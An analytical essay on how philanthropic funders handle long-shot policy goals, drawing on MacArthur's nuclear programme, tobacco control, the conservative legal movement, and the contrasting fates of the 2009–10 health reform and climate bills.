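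MacArthur's own summary of the evaluation supports part of her argument. It warns that the evaluators did not set out to assess the wider field or grantees' work in general, and that applying the findings more broadly would be "a misuse of this report". Leaving the field was a much broader decision than ending the strategy. Gienapp and colleagues had pointed to remaining opportunities, such as supporting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and working out how to manage the risks of new reactors. They also finished collecting data before the 2020 election. In February 2021, the United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which the evaluators had listed as at risk.

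In MacArthur's defence, it set a goal with a date, paid outsiders to check progress and acted on their unfavourable findings. Funders of long shots rarely do this. MacArthur was also free to decide that the money would do more good elsewhere, but the evaluation could not show that, because it did not compare nuclear grants with anything else.

Five years without a breakthrough is weak evidence against a programme in a field that depends on rare openings. If an opening as large as the one in 1991 has a one in ten chance of appearing in any year, the chance that none appears in five years is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. Even an excellent programme would therefore probably have no great victory to report. Five years without one should raise the odds that the work is useless by a factor of 1.7 at most. Twenty years would raise them by a factor of about eight, so this argument does not justify renewing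 grants indefinitely.

A funder that accepts this needs something else to check in the meantime. Judging by the early nuclear grants, it could ask whether officials of both parties know the experts and call them, whether usable plans exist, and whether grantees act on small opportunities. On the evaluators' evidence, MacArthur's grantees did well at producing plans and acting on small opportunities, but less well with Congress, where few members were engaged and the debate was highly partisan. A funder could have used those results to move money between grantees.

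### A field with $47 million a year

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) estimates that private funders gave about $47 million a year to work on nuclear issues, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or a third. Toma's figures come from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network she had led, which keeps the only database on such grants. Rohlfing cited MacArthur's own estimate that its share was 45 percent, but that counts only money for civil society groups, mainly American ones. Inside Philanthropy put MacArthur's giving at about $20 million a year, and dividing MacArthur's total by the length of the programme gives about $18 million.

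The expected loss was smaller than the gross figures suggest. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give about $10 million a year, so Toma estimated a gap of $5 million a year after 2023. She still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible" loss of expertise. A new donor may not fund the same groups, and some of MacArthur's grantees had few other major supporters. Toma was writing to attract new funders, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

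The evidence since then is less dramatic but not reassuring. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews with 68 people. The foundation gave $12.8 million in flexible grants to ten organisations it considered essential to the field. Nearly half had found at least some replacement money, but most still worried about continuing their work as before. Nobody has counted how many experts left the field. The evaluators concluded that MacArthur had left at "a sensitive moment", and its own staff said it should have had a concrete exit plan from the start.

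Those ten grants cost about $4 million a year, roughly a quarter of what MacArthur had been spending. They covered only part of the organisations' budgets, but a funder could drop an unrealistic goal and still afford similar grants for a long time. Such grants would also have protected the people most likely to leave. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to go, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

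## Building fields and institutions before there is a bill

MacArthur's last nuclear grants kept experts at work without requiring them to win a particular treaty. Some funders start with this kind of grant, paying for research, training and new organisations years before anyone has drafted a law to campaign for. People in philanthropy call this field-building. These funders give up the clearest test of a long-shot policy bet, because for a long time there is no vote to win or lose. By the time a vote comes, many other people have usually joined the effort, so the funder's own contribution is hard to isolate.

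### Tobacco: research first, then coalitions

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had little experience with tobacco when Steve Schroeder became its president in 1990 and committed it to reducing smoking. It spent nearly $700 million on tobacco between 1991 and 2009. Soskis's review for Open Philanthropy, *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), relies mostly on the foundation's own evaluations, because independent histories of the fight over smoking barely mention the foundation.

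The foundation started with research. In January 1992 its board approved $5 million over two years to study which government policies reduce smoking, when most tobacco researchers worked on patterns of use and cancer rates. The programme paid for 22 projects. About a quarter of the researchers with early grants said they were fairly new to tobacco policy. The economist Frank Chaloupka used a grant to show that higher prices reduce smoking among teenagers and young adults, which became a main argument for cigarette taxes. John Slade, a researcher in New Jersey, searched court papers, patents and company documents for evidence that tobacco met the legal definition of a drug. The Food and Drug Administration cited his work in 1996 when it moved to regulate nicotine.

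The foundation then funded organisations. From 1994 its SmokeLess States programme gave money to state coalitions, often based at groups such as the American Cancer Society. The programme eventually reached 48 coalitions and cost roughly $100 million. Because the foundation could not pay for lobbying, it required the coalitions to raise matching money that could be used for it. In January 1996 the foundation gave $20 million to start what became the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a national centre for strategy and publicity, and two later grants brought the total to $84 million.

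Karnofsky noted that the foundation was already spending about $20 million a year by 1993 but had little progress to show until after 1996. Adult smoking rates had stopped falling in the early 1990s, and the rate among high school students rose until 1997. An evaluator who judged the programme by smoking rates after five years would have called it a failure. The board instead created Tobacco-Free Kids, greatly increased funding for state coalitions and told them to concentrate on changing laws. It had some grounds for doing so, since by January 1997 its researchers had published 39 peer-reviewed articles, and the price research pointed to a policy that states could adopt. By 2004, 35 of the states with coalitions had raised their cigarette taxes, by an average of 51 cents a pack.

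### Counting the smokers

In 2009 the foundation hired the Center for Public Program Evaluation to assess the whole effort. The evaluators estimated that between 5.3 million and 14.2 million fewer people smoked because of tobacco control, though the two ends of that range measure different things.

The lower figure comes from a simulation in *The Impact of Tax and Smoke-Free Air Policy Changes* (Chaloupka, Levy and Huang, 2011), which estimated how many more people would have smoked in 2010 without three changes since 1993. It attributed about 2.4 million fewer smokers to state and federal tax increases, 1.7 million to state smoking bans, and roughly 1.3 million to the higher prices that tobacco companies charged after their 1998 legal settlement with the states. In slides on the same work, *IMPACT* (2011), Chaloupka warned that the total was probably too low because the model left out city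 taxes, advertising campaigns and help for people trying to quit.

For the upper figure, the evaluators compared smoking in 2009 with what it would have been at earlier rates. There would have been 11.4 million more adult smokers at the 1990 rate and 2.8 million more high school smokers at the 1997 rate. This method counts everyone who quit or never started, for any reason. It also measures teenage smoking from its peak, which makes the fall look as large as possible. Americans had been smoking less since the 1960s, so some decline would probably have resumed without a campaign.

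Neither figure is an estimate of what the foundation achieved, because two federal health agencies and many states ran their own programmes in the same years. According to Ditkoff and Grindle, more than 500 towns and cities had passed rules to protect nonsmokers by 1992, before most of the foundation's money arrived. After the settlement, the American Legacy Foundation spent $100 million to $200 million a year on anti-smoking advertisements. The evaluators tried to calculate the foundation's share and gave up, comparing the task to deciding how much of a football team's score belongs to the coach. They could not link particular state laws to grants either. They found only that the number of laws and the funding rose together, which does not show that one caused the other.

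Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011) repeats the evaluators' warning that nobody can divide credit for the results among the funders. Philanthropy Roundtable's admiring account, *Campaigning Against Tobacco*, is less careful. It credits the foundation's money with hastening the Synar Amendment, which requires states to stop tobacco sales to minors, but Congress passed the amendment in July 1992, six months after the foundation's board approved its first research programme.

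The evaluators also calculated that the foundation had spent $29 for each year of life saved, much less than the $80 Karnofsky gave for GiveWell's top charity. But the $29 figure depends on two generous assumptions. It must count the 2.1 million deaths that the model projects the new policies will prevent by 2063, since $700 million spread over the 60,000 deaths prevented by 2010 comes to more than $11,000 each. It also gives the foundation all the credit. If the foundation deserves less than about 36 percent, the cost rises above $80.

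Some of the gains may not have lasted. The foundation's new president decided in 2003 to wind down the tobacco programme and turn to childhood obesity. Soskis reports that state coalitions tended to fade once the funding ended, and that smoking rates levelled off from 2004 and rose slightly at the end of the decade. The laws stayed in force, although inflation slowly reduces the value of a tax fixed in cents.

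### The conservative lawyers who failed first

The conservative legal movement had a much smaller budget and a less definite goal. Its donors wanted to change how American lawyers and judges thought. The fullest history is Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). Unlike most of this literature, it covers failures as well as successes. Luke Muehlhauser summarised the book in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), a set of short histories of fields he chose partly because they resembled early research on the risks of advanced AI.

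In the 1970s conservative donors copied the liberal public-interest law firms, nonprofits that sue on behalf of causes. *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"* (Southworth 2005) describes the new firms' weaknesses. The Olin, Scaife and Pew foundations supported them, but so did businesses, whose interests often decided which cases the firms took. Most were in cities such as Sacramento, Denver and Atlanta, far from federal policymakers. They mostly filed amicus briefs, arguments submitted in other people's cases. One founder wanted regulators to know that they would face a lawsuit whichever way they ruled, which might slow down the liberal firms but did not give judges a new idea to adopt.

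The Scaife Foundation paid a lawyer, Michael Horowitz, to examine the firms. He called most of their lawyers "appallingly mediocre" and argued that nobody would take the firms seriously while they were adjuncts of business. He advised donors to stop funding most of them and instead fund groups in Washington that specialised in particular issues, recruited top law graduates, competed for respect in the universities and argued from principle.

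Many conservative foundations followed this advice and had moved their money by the 1990s. According to City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business*, Horowitz's proposals became a blueprint for the Center for Individual Rights and the Institute for Justice, founded in 1989 and 1991. These firms brought their own cases, sometimes for sympathetic clients such as poor children in bad schools. Both took significant cases to the Supreme Court, and Teles thinks none of the earlier firms came close to their record.

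This is better evidence than most success stories provide, because donors with the same politics tried two methods and one worked much better. It is still not a clean test, because Reagan and Bush had spent a decade appointing federal judges by the time the second group of firms began to win. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have?*, a review of Teles's book, also ties the movement's rise to the wider decline of the New Deal political order.

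Students founded the Federalist Society in the early 1980s because they felt alienated at mostly liberal law schools. Its debates, lectures and conferences helped conservative lawyers meet, test their arguments and later find one another jobs in government. Teles stresses that this network was a by-product. People came because the debates were interesting, and he doubts that building a network directly, or copying the Society for another cause, would get the same result. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, takes the main finding of Teles's book to be that public demand for legal change achieves little without trained advocates and firms to pursue it.

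### Law and economics

The movement first succeeded in academia. Law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Henry Manne, a law professor, did the most to spread it. He raised money for economics courses for law professors and federal judges, and for fellowships that sent economists to law school. Of the 33 fellows, 16 became academics.

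Manne's work led the John M. Olin Foundation to law and economics, and the foundation was the field's largest funder for decades. From the early 1980s it paid for programmes at leading law schools. It started with schools such as Chicago, Yale and Harvard, and this put pressure on others to have a programme too. Eight more schools followed between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989, less than the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent on tobacco control in three months of 1993.

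Few field-building efforts have left evidence as good as Manne's course for judges. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) found that almost half of federal judges took the course between 1976 and 1999, and they compared judges' decisions before and after attending. The course usually had too many applicants and admitted judges in order of application, so early attendees were probably not very different from later ones. They found that after the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulators more often, were more lenient on antitrust and gave longer criminal sentences. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that judges who had not attended began using more economic language after sitting on cases with colleagues who had.

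So a training course changed policy without anybody passing a law, though longer prison sentences may not have been what every donor wanted. A funder who makes a field respectable should also expect to lose control of it. As law and economics became mainstream, moderate liberals came to dominate it rather than the free-market scholars Olin preferred, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics*.

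### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that barely grew. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Only about 250 people had been preserved between the 1960s and the time he wrote. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal to build almost anything atom by atom with tiny machines. When the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, it largely left Drexler out and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

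Advocates of both ideas went to the general public before they had done much technical work, and they received enthusiastic press coverage. Scientists in neighbouring fields resented this, partly because some wrongly assumed that the publicity was bringing in a lot of money. The advocates also spoke dismissively of those scientists, who were the people they most needed to recruit. The scientists then shut them out. According to a history written by a cryonicist, researchers who studied the effects of cold on living tissue called cryonicists frauds, changed a professional society's rules to keep them from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

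Muehlhauser was very unsure how much this mattered. Scientists may have rejected both ideas simply because they doubted that either would work, in which case politer advocates would have done no better.

Rudeness alone doesn't seem to be fatal to a new field. Law and economics scholars were quite insulting to other legal scholars. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered colleagues spending six weeks on family law and then publishing articles in which they called everyone in the field entirely wrong. He joked that the family law scholars replied that they were only 80 percent wrong. But Baird's colleagues held posts at a leading university and published in law reviews, where other scholars could check, answer and build on their work. Cryonicists had much less to offer a sceptical biologist. A funder who enters a field at that stage can pay for technical work before paying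 for publicity.

### Patience and unrestricted money

| Case | How long donors stayed | How much they directed grantees | Early results and response | Established experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 18 years | Closely, towards set policies | Poor; the board spent more and focused on laws | Partners and grantees |
| Law and economics | Decades | Loosely at first, more actively later | Good | Opposed by some, then absorbed |
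| First conservative law firms | More than a decade | Business donors influenced the cases | Poor; donors paid for a critique and moved their money | Dismissive |
| Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology | Decades | Not recorded | Poor; supporters kept the fields alive | Hostile |

How donors responded to poor results distinguishes the successes from the failures better than patience does, since philanthropists also supported cryonics and nanotechnology for decades. The tobacco board had research showing which laws to seek, and the conservative foundations paid someone to explain why they were losing. Both then changed what they funded. Teles found that the existing conservative groups changed much later, if at all, so the donors had to back new ones.

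The cases give mixed evidence on general operating support. The argument for it is strongest in field-building, because nobody can know which skill or study will matter ten years later. Unrestricted money lets an organisation keep good staff between projects and act quickly when an opportunity comes, but it can also let a weak organisation survive for years. Conservative donors came close to this approach. According to Teles, they accepted vague, distant goals when they trusted the person in charge, and judged progress from personal knowledge rather than measurements. Karnofsky similarly advises supporting strong leaders with few conditions, and he told Wiblin and Harris that a donor could back people organising around a cause and see where it goes.

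The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation did nearly the opposite with its state coalitions. It told them which kinds of law to pursue, asked for concrete plans, and from 2000 paid only for policy work. That was sensible once research had identified the best policies and what remained was to pass similar laws in dozens of states. The conservative donors wanted new legal arguments, which they could not have specified in a grant agreement. A funder might reasonably start with flexible grants and add restrictions once it knows what it wants.

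Loose grant terms do not guarantee independence, though. The first conservative law firms depended on local businesses for funding, and they tended to put those businesses' profits ahead of their own principles when the two conflicted. An organisation with several kinds of donor is better protected from this than one with a single generous donor, even if that donor sets no written conditions.

### When the problem will not wait

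One objection is that building fields slowly suits only slow-moving problems. Smoking was going to kill people for decades whatever anyone did in 1991, so a programme that took six years to show results was still worthwhile. But if governments will make their most important decisions on a new technology within a few years, a funder who pays for doctoral students may not get its experts until after those decisions.

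How much a slow build matters depends on how often openings to change policy come and whether there will be more than one. Suppose only the first opening matters and it has a 10 percent chance of coming in any year. A field that takes ten years to build has a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of being ready in time, while one that takes three years has a 73 percent chance. If the yearly chance of an opening is 30 percent, those figures fall to 3 percent and 34 percent. If openings recur, a field that misses one can use the next, as the nuclear experts whom foundations had kept in place did in 1991.

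Philanthropists have also built some fields quickly. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, they spent about $10 million to $20 million on bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, founded in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars within three years. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were the recognised experts, and they had a lasting influence on early laws and rulings. They were lucky that American doctors had largely left the subject alone. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. A new field facing well-organised rivals would probably take longer to build.

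Tobacco-Free Kids moved even faster. Within a year of its first grant, one of its leaders was working with state attorneys general on a settlement with the tobacco companies, and by many accounts he was representing the White House. The organisation could move this quickly because the foundation had recruited people and groups already established in tobacco control. But the speed also brought it into a fight it was not ready to win. Many allies opposed negotiating at all, the resulting deal failed in the Senate, and campaigners regarded the weaker 1998 settlement as a great disappointment. Yet by Chaloupka's estimates, the price increases that followed the 1998 settlement account for about a quarter of the 5.3 million fewer smokers.

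Organisations can also use laws they did little to pass. Foundations helped start almost every major American environmental group of the 1960s and early 1970s. Those groups had almost no part in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and at first they didn't think it was very important. The Act became one of their most useful tools after they noticed that its vague wording on environmental impact statements allowed them to sue federal agencies, and judges read that wording broadly.

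A funder in a hurry can therefore still build a field, but should spend less on training beginners and more on people who could use what they learn straight away. The tobacco programme brought in researchers from economics, law and political science who already knew their methods and only had to learn a new subject. Manne's course had an effect even sooner because his students were already judges.

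## Health reform and the climate bill compared, 2007 to 2010

By 2007 the Republicans were losing ground, and many in Washington expected the Democrats to win the presidency and keep Congress in 2008. Two sets of foundations prepared for that opening. One wanted a law that would insure most uninsured Americans, and the other wanted a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions. Both campaigns reached the same Congress under President Barack Obama. Obama signed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010. The climate bill passed the House but never came to a vote in the Senate.

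These two campaigns offer as good a chance as any to see whether the way funders prepare affects the result, though they differed in many other ways. The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol compared them directly in *Naming the Problem* (2013). Soskis drew on 36 interviews to trace the money behind health reform in *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act*, written for Open Philanthropy.

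### Two ways of preparing

Health reformers agreed on most of the design before there was a president who would sign it. President Clinton's plan collapsed in 1994, partly because Democrats were divided over what they wanted. Over the next decade, advocates and economists settled on a compromise that kept private insurance but barred insurers from refusing people who were already ill. Everyone would have to buy coverage, with subsidies for those who could not afford it, and Medicaid would cover more poor people. Massachusetts passed a version in 2006 under a Republican governor, Mitt Romney. A foundation set up by the state's main insurer had paid for research there on what covering everyone would cost. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the main funder of the tobacco campaign, had paid for national studies since the 1990s. By 2008 the leading Democratic candidates had nearly the same plan.

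In 1993 the reformers had also lacked organised support outside Washington. Atlantic Philanthropies, founded by the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, had no programme on American health reform, but its president, Gara LaMarche, thought a Democratic victory would offer a historic chance. In 2007 Atlantic gave two groups small planning grants to build that support. Families USA, an established consumer group, proposed to work in 15 battleground states and leave the content of the bill to others. Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a new coalition of unions and community groups, proposed to organise in all 50 states and have every member sign the same principles first.

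Atlantic chose HCAN and gave it $26.5 million of the $47 million HCAN raised. Each group on HCAN's steering committee had to contribute two staff members and resources worth half a million dollars. HCAN spent more than $17 million on field work in 43 states and slightly more, 42 percent of its budget, on advertising. About 90 percent of the field money went to existing local groups, under contracts that listed the phone calls, meetings and press events they had to deliver. The organisers worked on Democrats who already supported reform as well as on undecided ones, because a supporter under attack at home might stop speaking out.

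Few American foundations could have copied Atlantic Philanthropies' grant to Health Care for America Now (HCAN), because HCAN was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied for specific legislation. Atlantic could make the grant because it was based in Bermuda, outside the US tax rules on foundations.

Climate funders had much more money than health reform funders. In August 2007 a group of environmental foundations published *Design to Win*, a strategy they had commissioned. It estimated that philanthropists were giving about $200 million a year to the most important climate work and called for another $600 million a year. One priority was a cap on carbon emissions in the United States and Europe. Major foundations then committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to ClimateWorks, a new foundation that would distribute the money around the world, with only part of it for the American bill.

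Under a cap-and-trade system, the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits within the limit. Congress had used the idea in 1990 to reduce acid rain, with support from a Republican president, and it had cost less than expected. The big environmental groups hoped to repeat that success. In January 2007 several of them, with more than two dozen chief executives, launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). Members paid $100,000 a year and spent two years bargaining over how fast emissions should fall and which industries should get free permits. In January 2009 they gave Congress a detailed blueprint.

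Other organisations ran the public campaigns. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had a budget of $80 million to $100 million a year, mostly for advertising. Clean Energy Works reportedly spent $50 million on advertising and had 200 organisers in 28 states, but it started only after the House had voted.

| Date | Health reform | Climate bill |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | Committees are drafting bills | House passes it, 219–212 |
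| August 2009 | Protesters disrupt public meetings; HCAN brings supporters | Protesters attack it too; supporters stage few events |
| November–December 2009 | House passes a bill, then the Senate does, with 60 votes | Senate compromises keep falling apart |
| January 2010 | Democrats lose their 60th Senate seat | Same |
| March 2010 | House accepts the Senate's bill, 219–212; Obama signs it | No agreed Senate bill |
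| July 2010 | Law in force | Senate leader Harry Reid gives up |

According to *Learning from past climate policy failures*, the House passed its climate bill on 26 June 2009, making it the first comprehensive climate bill to pass either chamber.

### Bargaining without public pressure

Skocpol thinks the climate campaigners did not account for how much the Republican party had changed. Democrats from coal and oil states would have voted no regardless, so the bill needed Republicans, and USCAP assumed that they would follow business. But the two parties had been moving apart on the environment. The gap between their average scores from the League of Conservation Voters, which rates members of Congress by their votes, grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. From early 2009, conservative Tea Party protesters also threatened to replace any Republican who compromised. John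 McCain, who had sponsored two cap-and-trade bills, abandoned the cause in 2010 when he faced a challenger from the right.

She also thinks the bargain weakened the environmental groups. A company could help write the bill inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against it, but the environmental groups had no second option, so they kept making concessions. The advertisements promised jobs and cleaner energy but hardly mentioned what was in the bill. In a May 2009 poll, 24 percent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents told families the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

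After the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts in January 2010, some of Obama's advisers wanted to settle for a smaller health bill. HCAN had campaigned for a "public option", a government-run insurance plan, but gave that up and pressed House Democrats to pass what they could. The climate bill had no comparable network behind it. The groups to the left of USCAP disliked the compromises on offer, and some opposed them.

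This explanation holds only if HCAN mattered, and the evidence that it did is suggestive but mostly second-hand. Soskis gives particular weight to requests for help. HCAN's Pennsylvania director reported that one congresswoman's office called "all the time" to ask for more supportive calls, so that she could say she was voting with her district. By the director's count, supporters outnumbered the Tea Party at about 40 of 44 public events there after the first protests, and four of the six wavering Democrats HCAN worked on voted for the final law. Two congressional aides separately told Soskis that HCAN helped keep the larger bill alive after Brown's win.

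Other people involved gave HCAN less credit. HCAN counted Betsy Markey, a Colorado Democrat, among the members it had helped to persuade, but her press secretary said it had very little to do with her decision. Markey had voted against the House bill after months of HCAN's campaigning and voted yes only once the Senate had changed it. Senate aides interviewed by Skocpol dismissed HCAN's efforts. Many people credit the House result to the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, who was famously good at counting and collecting votes.

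Atlantic had commissioned an evaluation before the law passed. Cramer and Novick, in *Executive Summary of Findings and Lessons from the HCAN Campaign*, drew on interviews with nearly 70 people. According to Soskis, they found HCAN's precise influence difficult to gauge but were certain that it was a major contributor. They listed eight traits of successful advocacy and checked whether HCAN had them. A losing campaign could have all eight, so this is better evidence of HCAN's quality than of its effect. At a board meeting in July 2010, Feeney doubted that anyone could tell whether his foundation had made a real difference.

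### Other explanations for the climate bill's defeat

Skocpol's conclusion suited the Rockefeller Family Fund, which commissioned her report. The fund's director, Lee Wasserman, had already written that few presidents or Congresses overturn powerful interests without public pressure. That does not make her wrong, and *Climate legislation and the 111th Congress*, a separate study by Loewentheil at Yale, also concluded that environmental groups could not win through insider efforts alone.

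Her critics had several other explanations, and the one with the best evidence is the Senate's 60-vote rule. Opponents there can block most bills by prolonging debate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Bills passed through a procedure called budget reconciliation need only a simple majority. Democrats reserved reconciliation for health reform, with White House support, and used it for the final amendments after they lost their 60th seat. They ruled it out for the climate bill. Joe Romm, in the environmental magazine Grist, called this the biggest strategic mistake of the campaign.

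Romm drew on a book by the journalist Eric Pooley, who had followed the negotiations as they happened. In March 2009 Reid told two USCAP leaders, Jim Rogers of Duke Energy and Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund, that he might use reconciliation for the climate bill. They talked him out of it. Rogers wanted the 60-vote rule to ensure that the bill would meet his company's terms. If this account is right, it supports both Romm and Skocpol, because the environmental groups' business partner helped close off the easiest way to pass the bill.

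A simple majority might still have been hard to find. In Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, Skocpol replied that many Midwestern Democrats did not want majority rule on this subject, since it would have forced them to choose between their party and their state's industries. The 2003 vote, in which ten Democratic senators opposed an earlier version, suggests the result would have been close. In late 2009 the Democrats and their allies had 60 seats, so they could have lost no more than ten and still passed the bill on the vice president's casting vote.

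Some campaigners blamed Obama for putting health first and saying little about climate change. Skocpol heard nearly the same complaint from health reform campaigners, whose bill passed. She also notes that the White House helped collect votes for the House climate bill months before it did so for health reform. David Roberts, who had covered the climate bill for Grist, thought Obama was a "sideshow" who could not have changed the outcome. Romm's criticism of Obama is stronger on procedure than on speeches, because Obama's team supported reconciliation for the health bill but not the climate bill.

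The recession was the other common explanation for the climate bill's failure. Skocpol answers that both bills moved forward in 2009 in the same bad economy. The recession did not stop either bill from starting, but it may have hurt the climate bill more, because people who fear losing their jobs have a reason to want insurance that does not depend on an employer and a reason to oppose higher energy prices. Roberts thought the climate bill would have passed without the recession or without the filibuster, and that everyone would then have praised USCAP's strategy.

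The difference in outcomes may also be partly chance. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* notes that most attempts to pass a law fail because American politics is full of obstacles. Mother Jones' *Is Cap and Trade To Blame* called the climate bill "a long shot". Obama wanted both bills, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that eight in 12 changes that an administration wanted succeeded. Winning one of two is therefore close to what a funder should expect, even if the campaigns were equally good.

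The two results are weak evidence by themselves, as a rough calculation shows. If organising outside Washington makes no difference and each bill had a 50 percent chance of passing, the probability that health would pass and climate would fail was 25 percent. If organising raises the chance of passage from 40 to 60 percent, that probability was 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The results therefore favour Skocpol's theory over the alternative by less than one and a half to one, before allowing for everything else that differed.

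The health law gave people something they could use, while the climate bill mostly divided costs between industries. Health reform had also been a Democratic goal for decades, and the party could pass it with its own votes. Like the climate bill's backers, health reformers made insider deals. Washington Monthly credits part of Obama's success to help from the drug industry, and the hospitals agreed to accept $155 billion in cost reductions over ten years. Because the health campaign used both outside pressure and insider bargaining, it does not show that pressure works better than bargaining.

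Pooley later joined the Environmental Defense Fund. In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, he defended USCAP on similar grounds, arguing that it was never meant to carry the bill alone and was the main reason the House passed it. Skocpol's evidence does not contradict this, since by her account the climate side lacked the grassroots half of the campaign.

The bill's content may also have mattered more than the campaign. King's College London's *Unlearning climate change* reviews a book by the political scientists Roger Karapin and David Vogel, who argue that federal climate policies have passed only when they were narrow and put no new costs on industry. Cap and trade was broad and would have put new costs on industry, and more organising would not have changed either fact.

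Atlantic Philanthropies did not repeat its success on health reform when it turned to immigration. It spent 11 years and $70 million on immigration reform, one of its biggest bets, but Congress never passed a comprehensive bill.

Skocpol's account is still useful to a funder, though more for the particular moments it identifies than for the contrast between a win and a loss. At the meetings of August 2009 and in the weeks after Brown's election, health reform had organised supporters and the climate bill did not. Nobody can say that a network would have saved the climate bill. But a campaign that expects a hard vote should probably decide beforehand who will keep pressing for it if the first plan fails, and those people need to be in place before the vote. HCAN had such people in place, and Clean Energy Works mostly did not.

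### Second attempts, and how long the laws lasted

An evaluator looking at health reform at the end of 1994 would have judged it a disaster. The insurance industry had spent $20 million on an advertising campaign in which a fictional couple, Harry and Louise, worried about the fine print. Frightened Democrats never brought Clinton's plan to a vote. An energy tax meant to reduce emissions also failed, passing the House but never becoming law, according to Progressive Hub's *After decades of failed climate bills, it's worth asking*.

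Both causes had to wait until one party controlled the presidency and both chambers again.

| Democratic control | Health | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 | Clinton's plan never reaches a vote | Energy tax passes the House and dies |
| 2009–10 | Affordable Care Act | Cap and trade passes the House and dies |
| 2021–22 | Larger insurance subsidies, for a limited period | Inflation Reduction Act |

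The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was the largest climate law the United States had passed. Unlike the 2009 bill, it offered tax credits for clean energy instead of capping emissions, and Democrats passed it through reconciliation, with no Republican votes. It gives some support to every explanation of the 2010 defeat. Democrats used the procedure Romm had wanted, and the law paid industry more than it charged, in line with Karapin and Vogel's rule. In the years between, climate activists had also built the kind of influence inside the Democratic Party that Skocpol had recommended.

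A first defeat is therefore weak evidence against a cause, and only slightly stronger evidence against a campaign. If a well-run campaign for a major law has a 30 percent chance of success and a badly run one has 10 percent, one loss should lower the odds that the campaign was well run by only about 22 percent (0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78), while one win should triple them. A funder learns more from asking why the campaign lost and what it left behind.

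Health reformers responded better to their defeat in 1994 than climate campaigners did to theirs in 2010. The health reformers had lost partly because the left wanted a different plan and because the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills cost, had labelled parts of their plan as taxes. They worked on both problems for the next 15 years. After 2010, Skocpol found, most people in the environmental movement blamed others and recommended more of what they already wanted. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations are losing the fight against climate change* found that few climate funders had published any assessment of their work. Despite this poor post-mortem, climate campaigners had a law within 12 years, four fewer than health reformers had needed.

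Losing can also do damage. Skocpol argues that the attempt to pass cap and trade helped to mobilise its opponents. In the 2010 elections, 19 of the 20 serious Republican challengers for the Senate said climate science was inconclusive or wrong. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the party had been moving in that direction for years. Delay also does more harm when the problem accumulates. The climate activist Bill McKibben argued in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that half a health reform still helps people, but a small price on carbon would achieve much less after years of delay than it would have done a decade or two earlier.

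Laws can also be weakened after they pass. Skocpol predicted in 2013 that the health law, however imperfect, would be hard to undo, and so far she has mostly been right. In 2012 the Supreme Court let states refuse the expansion of Medicaid. In 2017 the Senate came within one vote of repealing much of the law, and later that year Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. A 2025 tax and spending law requires many adults covered by the Medicaid expansion to show that they work, starting by 2027, and Congress let the larger subsidies of 2021 expire at the end of 2025. But the insurance marketplaces, the basic subsidies and the ban on refusing people who are ill have all survived.

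The climate law has lost more, and sooner. Under the same 2025 law, the tax credits for buying electric cars expired that September and those for home solar panels expired at the end of the year. To qualify for their credits, new wind and solar farms had to start construction by early July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027. Congress left credits for nuclear power and battery storage, among others, in place for longer.

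The most likely reason for the difference is that more people depended on the Affordable Care Act when its opponents returned to power. By 2017 it had given millions of people insurance, and they could explain to a senator what repeal would do to them. The climate law was less than three years old in 2025, and much of its money was for companies that had not yet built anything. This is a guess from two cases, with the same weakness as Skocpol's comparison, but it suggests that a funder should ask who will defend a law in its early years, when few people have felt its benefits.

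Atlantic did not plan for the work needed after the law passed. HCAN closed around the start of 2014, just as the main insurance provisions took effect and three years before the most serious attempt at repeal. In the Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Could Foundations Have Mounted A Better Defense of the Affordable Care Act?*, Steve McConnell, who had run Atlantic's US programmes, recalled that health reform had no home inside the foundation because Atlantic had added it to take advantage of a rare chance. He still thought the bet was right. If he were advising the foundation again, he would have it set up a group at the start to work out what the law would need after passage, though he admitted that hearing the full cost might have scared people away from making the grant.

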